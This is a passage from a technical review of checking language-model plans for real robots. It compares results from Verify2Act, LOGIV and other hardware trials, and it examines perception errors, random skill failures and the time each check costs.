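In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) used a low-cost arm that moves coloured blocks. GPT-4o proposes three plans, and a learned world model predicts the result of each as image features rather than a picture. Another neural network, the critic, estimates whether the predicted steps are consistent and whether the goal is met at the end. If no plan passes, GPT-4o tries again up to twice. If there is still no approved plan, the arm executes the best of the rejected ones.

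The experiment included six tasks, such as stacking blocks or clearing them into a bin, each run ten times. Both versions used the same language model and movement skills.

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 32 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Correct plans | 56 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Successful steps | 69.2% | 82.5% |
| Planning time per call | 3.4 s | 24.0 s |
| Time per episode | 81 s | 109 s |

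Better plans explain little of the check's large apparent benefit. The check can have prevented at most four wrong plans. Even if it prevented all four, and correct plans succeeded as often as they did without the check (32 of 56), the number of successes would have risen only to about 34. The rest of the improvement came from fewer failed grasps and placements, and Eze and Crick do not explain why these failures decreased. The critic may prefer plans that are easier to carry out, or conditions may have differed between the two sets of trials. An operator judged each result. The published outcomes for the trials without the check add up to 103.3%, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong.

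The arm did much worse with other world models. With one that generates images of the results, it succeeded in 28 episodes, fewer than without any check. With a weaker feature-based model, it succeeded in 37, but 38% of the plans it executed had never passed the check. These unapproved plans succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the approved ones (59%), so approval did not predict success.

In simulation, Verify2Act raised the success rate from 17% to 58% on a task with cluttered nuts, but only from 70% to 75% on sequences of five tasks. The 30-point gain on the real arm falls between these two gains, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

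*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match because it uses the same control model, π0.5, in simulation and on real two-armed robots. π0.5 turns camera images and short instructions into movements. LOGIV adds a classical planner that writes a plan and a graph that records which later actions depend on each result. Before and after every action, GPT-4o extracts facts from the camera images, and the system compares them with the plan. If something the rest of the plan needs is no longer true, the planner repairs the affected part of the plan. If a fact remains unclear after three more observations, the robot stops.

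| Setting | π0.5 alone | With LOGIV |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin V2, simulated | 56% | 72% |
| BiCoord, simulated | 39% | 50% |
| Three real tasks | 12 of 30 (40%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The gain in real-world trials is about as large as the gains in simulation, which is encouraging. But a difference of five successes in 30 trials could easily be due to chance, and Lu, Xie and colleagues describe it as a trend rather than a precise effect.

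The task results also suggest that much of the improvement came from checks after the action. The robot put a tomato in a bowl nine times instead of seven because it noticed when it had grasped nothing or let go too early. It completed a block structure five times instead of three because it noticed when its arm had knocked an earlier block out of place. It plugged in a network cable three times instead of twice. In most of the remaining cable failures, the plug was lined up but did not click in, which better planning would not fix.

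Other hardware trials include checks but don't test the same robot without them. *AgenticJevNav* (2026) describes a robot that searches for objects and checks its progress when certain events occur. It succeeded in 21 of 30 trials. The failures included two collisions, two arrivals at the wrong object and four timeouts. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), an agent measures the scene, writes and runs a program for the arm, then looks at the result. It completed 30 of 45 trials without help, but the arm made seven protective stops. The trials took 15.8 hours, or about 21 minutes each.

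There is still less evidence for robots and other physical equipment than for software agents. PerceptTwin's gains, for example, came only from simulation. Nobody has yet shown on hardware how much checking a plan before execution helps when everything else, including the checks after execution, stays the same.

### Perception errors

If a real robot misreads a camera image, the checker can end up testing the plan against false information. Lu, Xie and colleagues therefore state that their plan validation does not guarantee accurate perception.

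Eze and Crick tested how much the input image affects their checker's ranking of possible plans in 42 real scenes. With ordinary camera images, the checker put a correct plan first in 71.4% of the scenes. In another test on the same scenes, software first estimated the positions of the blocks and drew a clean image in the style of the training data. With these images, the checker put a correct plan first in 97.6% of the scenes. The world model and critic were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the image. Redrawing the scene this way works only for blocks lying on the table, and a kitchen contains many objects that are harder to measure.

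Some facts cannot be checked with a sensor. Mobipick, for example, cannot directly sense whether it is holding something, so o3 has to infer this from the robot's earlier actions. Mobipick therefore could not directly check whether its gripper was free, which the potato robot wrongly assumed at the microwave. If an object slipped out while Mobipick was carrying it, o3 might keep planning as though the robot still held it.

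### Skills that fail at random

In many simulated households, an action always succeeds if its preconditions hold. On Eze and Crick's robot arm, 17.5% of the steps failed even with the check, although all the plans were correct. A check before execution can prevent the robot from attempting a clearly impossible grasp, but it cannot be used to predict whether a possible grasp will slip.

Small failure rates compound over a long plan. Suppose each action in the corrected potato plan succeeds 82.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 22 actions is then 0.825²², or about 1.5%, even though the plan is correct. For a 90% chance, each action would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

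Retries help a great deal if the robot notices each failure and the failure does no damage:

| Retries allowed per action | Chance of completing 22 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| One | 50% |
| Two | 89% |

A better check before execution would not change any of these figures, because the plan is already correct. A robot with unreliable skills therefore benefits more from detecting a failed grasp immediately than from rechecking a correct plan.

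### How many checks fit

Each check takes time, and the information it relies on can become outdated while it runs. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting language models to robots, attributes the long delays between commands to slow thinking and limited internet speed. Lima and colleagues also ran their models remotely and expect a noticeable delay, but did not measure it.

The earlier model of how facts go out of date gives a rough limit. If a fact changes every T seconds on average, and the robot accepts at most a 5% chance of a change while it checks, the number of checks n that fit is:

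n ≤ 0.05 × T / t

Here t is the time for one check. If people move an object every two hours on average, the robot has about six minutes, enough for 15 checks of 24 seconds each, the length of a planning call in Verify2Act. For a fact that changes every two minutes, such as whether somebody is standing in front of the fridge, the robot has six seconds, which is too short for one such check.

In simulation, Verify2Act's world model predicts the result of a plan in 0.08 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for a model that generates images. A planning call on the real arm took 24 seconds, and much of that time therefore probably went to other work, such as writing the plans and correcting the camera image.

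Long actions need checks while they run. The robot Valdemar can keep driving away from its charging station after its battery becomes low, because the language model checks for events only after the drive ends. Lima and colleagues suggest monitoring events in parallel and making actions interruptible, or dividing long actions into shorter ones. Robots must also ignore answers that arrive too late. In one AgenticJevNav trial, the software discarded a response from the language model because the system's version number had changed while the model was generating it.
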